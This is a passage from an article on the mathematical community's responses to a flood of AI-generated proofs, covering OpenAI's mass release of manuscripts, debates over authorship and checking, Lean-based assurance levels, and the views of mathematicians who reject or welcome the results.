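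OpenAI's October release met some of these demands by including Lean code, the number of problems attempted and a procedure for revising papers. But the manuscripts appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and named only "OpenAI" as their author. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, found this highly unusual. He was more troubled that people called the problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had a chance to check the proofs.

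A group of professional mathematicians whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association went further. It called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Terence Tao reposted the statement, though he may not have agreed with all of it. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors or withdraw papers, and that research manuscripts always go through this process. Human preprints do too, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day, which no human author does.

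Journals and preprint servers can also limit what they accept. The declaration notes that many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use. In October, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a cap on preprints at arXiv, where mathematicians post most of their new work. In the model, a cap slows the arrival of claims without adding hours of reading, and it can't slow manuscripts that a company posts elsewhere.

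### Refusing AI, or sharing the work

Vladimir Lazić, a mathematician at Saarland University, rejects AI-written papers altogether. *Where I Stand on AI* (Lazić, 2026) describes how he thinks people produce papers labelled "AI generated, human verified". They have one AI system write a proof, often in a field they don't know well. A second system formalizes it as a kind of insurance, and a third writes it up. The human then polishes the text and adds references. He compares this to a professor who publishes a student's solution under the professor's own name after cosmetic changes. In his view, someone who only typed a prompt is not an author.

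Lazić's criticism applies to checking as well as credit, because "human verified" implies that a competent person has followed the proof. If the person has only seen a proof assistant accept it, the label is misleading, and "machine verified" would be more accurate. He also predicts that mathematicians will split into two groups, and that those who refuse AI will ignore what the others produce. This would save them a lot of reading, but anyone who ignored the unit distance result might still be trying to prove a false conjecture.

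Marco Trombetti, of the University of Naples, wants to organize the checking instead. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, simplify, explain or certify. Contributors would get credit, and everyone could see which problems AI systems had already tried, so that people don't pay for the same search twice. Trombetti has posted AI-written papers with claimed solutions to problems from a well-known list in group theory, without having checked every detail himself.

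The forum makes it easier to publish unchecked claims, but credit might also persuade people to spend more hours checking, so it could add to both sides of the model. Trombetti thinks Lean alone is not enough, because a proof should also teach its readers something. In his view, someone who turns fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument has made a real contribution to mathematics.

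Tao did work of this kind in July, when he published a "digestion" of an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small regions, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is easy to verify by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao's readers wanted to know where such a map could come from, which the verification does not explain. He used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations, which Lazić considers beyond farce.

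Kallel and El Louadi propose that AI companies report how many problems they attempted, how they chose them, how much they spent and who reviewed the formal statements. They also suggest labeling each result with one of four levels of assurance:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also put the formal statement in a separate file for others to examine.
3. A named expert has examined that statement.
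4. Someone has also argued in print that it matches the original question.

They place the August results at the second level and the May result, in effect, at the fourth. Such labels wouldn't reduce the backlog, but they would let readers see which claims were still in it.

### Those who welcome the results

Other mathematicians mainly welcome the supply of new results. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on the unit distance problem, called its solution an outstanding achievement and found it hard to overestimate what AI might do for mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, expects number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in geometry. Buzzard wrote in a July post that it would be crazy for a PhD student not to pay $200 a month for these tools, a line Lazić quotes with dismay.

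Litt thinks that AI, by working through whole lists of problems, vastly increases the attention that problems receive, which might help people decide where to direct their own. In the discussion that thezvi collected, Elliot Glazer expects important results to contain ideas that people can absorb in small pieces. Alex Kontorovich doubts that anyone would keep paying to produce mathematics that no human finds valuable. If they are right, people will tend to read the results most worth reading, and the rest of the backlog will matter little.

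Others in that discussion worry about who those readers will be. Alexander Gerko, who expects fifty years of progress in two, thinks there are already too few mathematicians to process the results. Litt's nightmare is that academics keep "playing the slot machine for theorems" and fail to train the next generation, which would leave less time for checking as the number of claims grew. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, and expects mathematicians to adapt.
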